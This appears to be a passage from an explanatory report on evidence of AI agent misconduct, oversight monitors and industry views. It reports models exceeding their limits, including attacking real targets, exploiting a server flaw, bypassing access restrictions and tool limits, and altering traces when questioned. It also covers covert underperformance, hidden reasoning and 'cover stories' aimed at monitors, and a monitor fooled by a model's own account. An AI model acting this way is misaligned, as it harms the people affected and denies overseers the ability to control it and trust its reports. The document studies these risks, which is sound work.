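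Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But an AI monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor relied on the account of the model it was checking, much as Groves had relied on Britain's assurance about Fuchs.

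Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less serious conduct, some of it on websites run by American federal, state and local government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and evaded the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and notified each agency. In these cases, too, Claude broke rules to finish a task. They are useful evidence because some came from Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, where nobody had asked it to attack anything.

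### Holding back and scheming

There is much less evidence of covert underperformance. Shenoy and colleagues, citing a 2026 OpenAI report, mention that some models have shown signs of it. The AISI case study gave its four models many chances to work below their ability and confirmed no cases. But withheld effort is harder to see in the record of a run than a forbidden action, so the small number of reports may be due to this as well as to its rarity.

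None of these results establishes scheming in Carlsmith's sense, because none shows a plan to gain power. The July incident comes closest to the looser definition of Shaffer Shane and colleagues, because Mythos 5 went outside its task and altered the traces it had left when a person questioned it. But it was deceiving outsiders to finish the task AISI had given it, whereas Fuchs had a second purpose that his employers knew nothing about.

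The most worrying claim comes from anonymous researchers. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, reports their claim that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If accurate, this would be evidence that the models deceive their developers, but it would not show whether they were hiding a long-term goal or just ordinary cheating.

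### Staged tests and ordinary work

Most of this evidence comes from situations that researchers built to bring out bad behaviour. Vaid's problems had no honest way to pass. In the cybersecurity tests, researchers asked models to attack something and removed the usual safeguards. The percentages are therefore no guide to how often an agent would misbehave on a task such as checking the units in an engineering report.

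A model's suspicions can also distort a test in either direction. A model that thinks the people it is dealing with are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test may overstate how badly it behaves. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's 100-scenario runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% is hard to interpret. The test may instead understate bad behavior if the model suspects that its conduct is being tested and behaves better than usual. Both could happen in the same study, and researchers have no reliable way to correct for them.

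Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model has stated that its surroundings are simulated. This seems right, because Mythos 5 made the same claim while it was attacking real people. A model that misbehaves in a test because it believes its surroundings are simulated can do real harm if it forms the same belief in deployment.

Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected incidents from ordinary use, but people post what surprises them, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for incidents like the four it had disclosed and found no others as severe. But the records came mostly from its own testing and training, and in many of those runs the model had no internet access, so it could not have done the same thing.

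Severe misconduct appears to be rare in ordinary work, but milder rule-breaking does not appear especially rare. An integrator would have to plan for both, since a large project might give agents millions of tasks.

### What the companies and their staff believe

Anthropic judged that the misconduct in its four incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that the safeguards on its released models would provide further protection. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. This weakens the reassurance somewhat, because tests that missed one serious problem may have missed others.

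Delaney and colleagues explain that laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to describe in writing how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws set no minimum standard for the plans, so a company can comply by following a weak one. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months.

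Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem had a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees believed executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

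These sources may not be representative, since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The companies have a commercial interest in sounding calm, but neither flatly denied the concerns. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The employees' concerns may also be compatible with Anthropic's reassurance in September, which was mainly about the ordinary use of released models with their safeguards on. The employees were talking about stronger models that the public has not seen.

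Some people at AI companies have suggested keeping the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal models can be risky because, as Delaney and colleagues note, they often have access to the company's training systems, safety tests and security controls, and outsiders rarely get to examine them.
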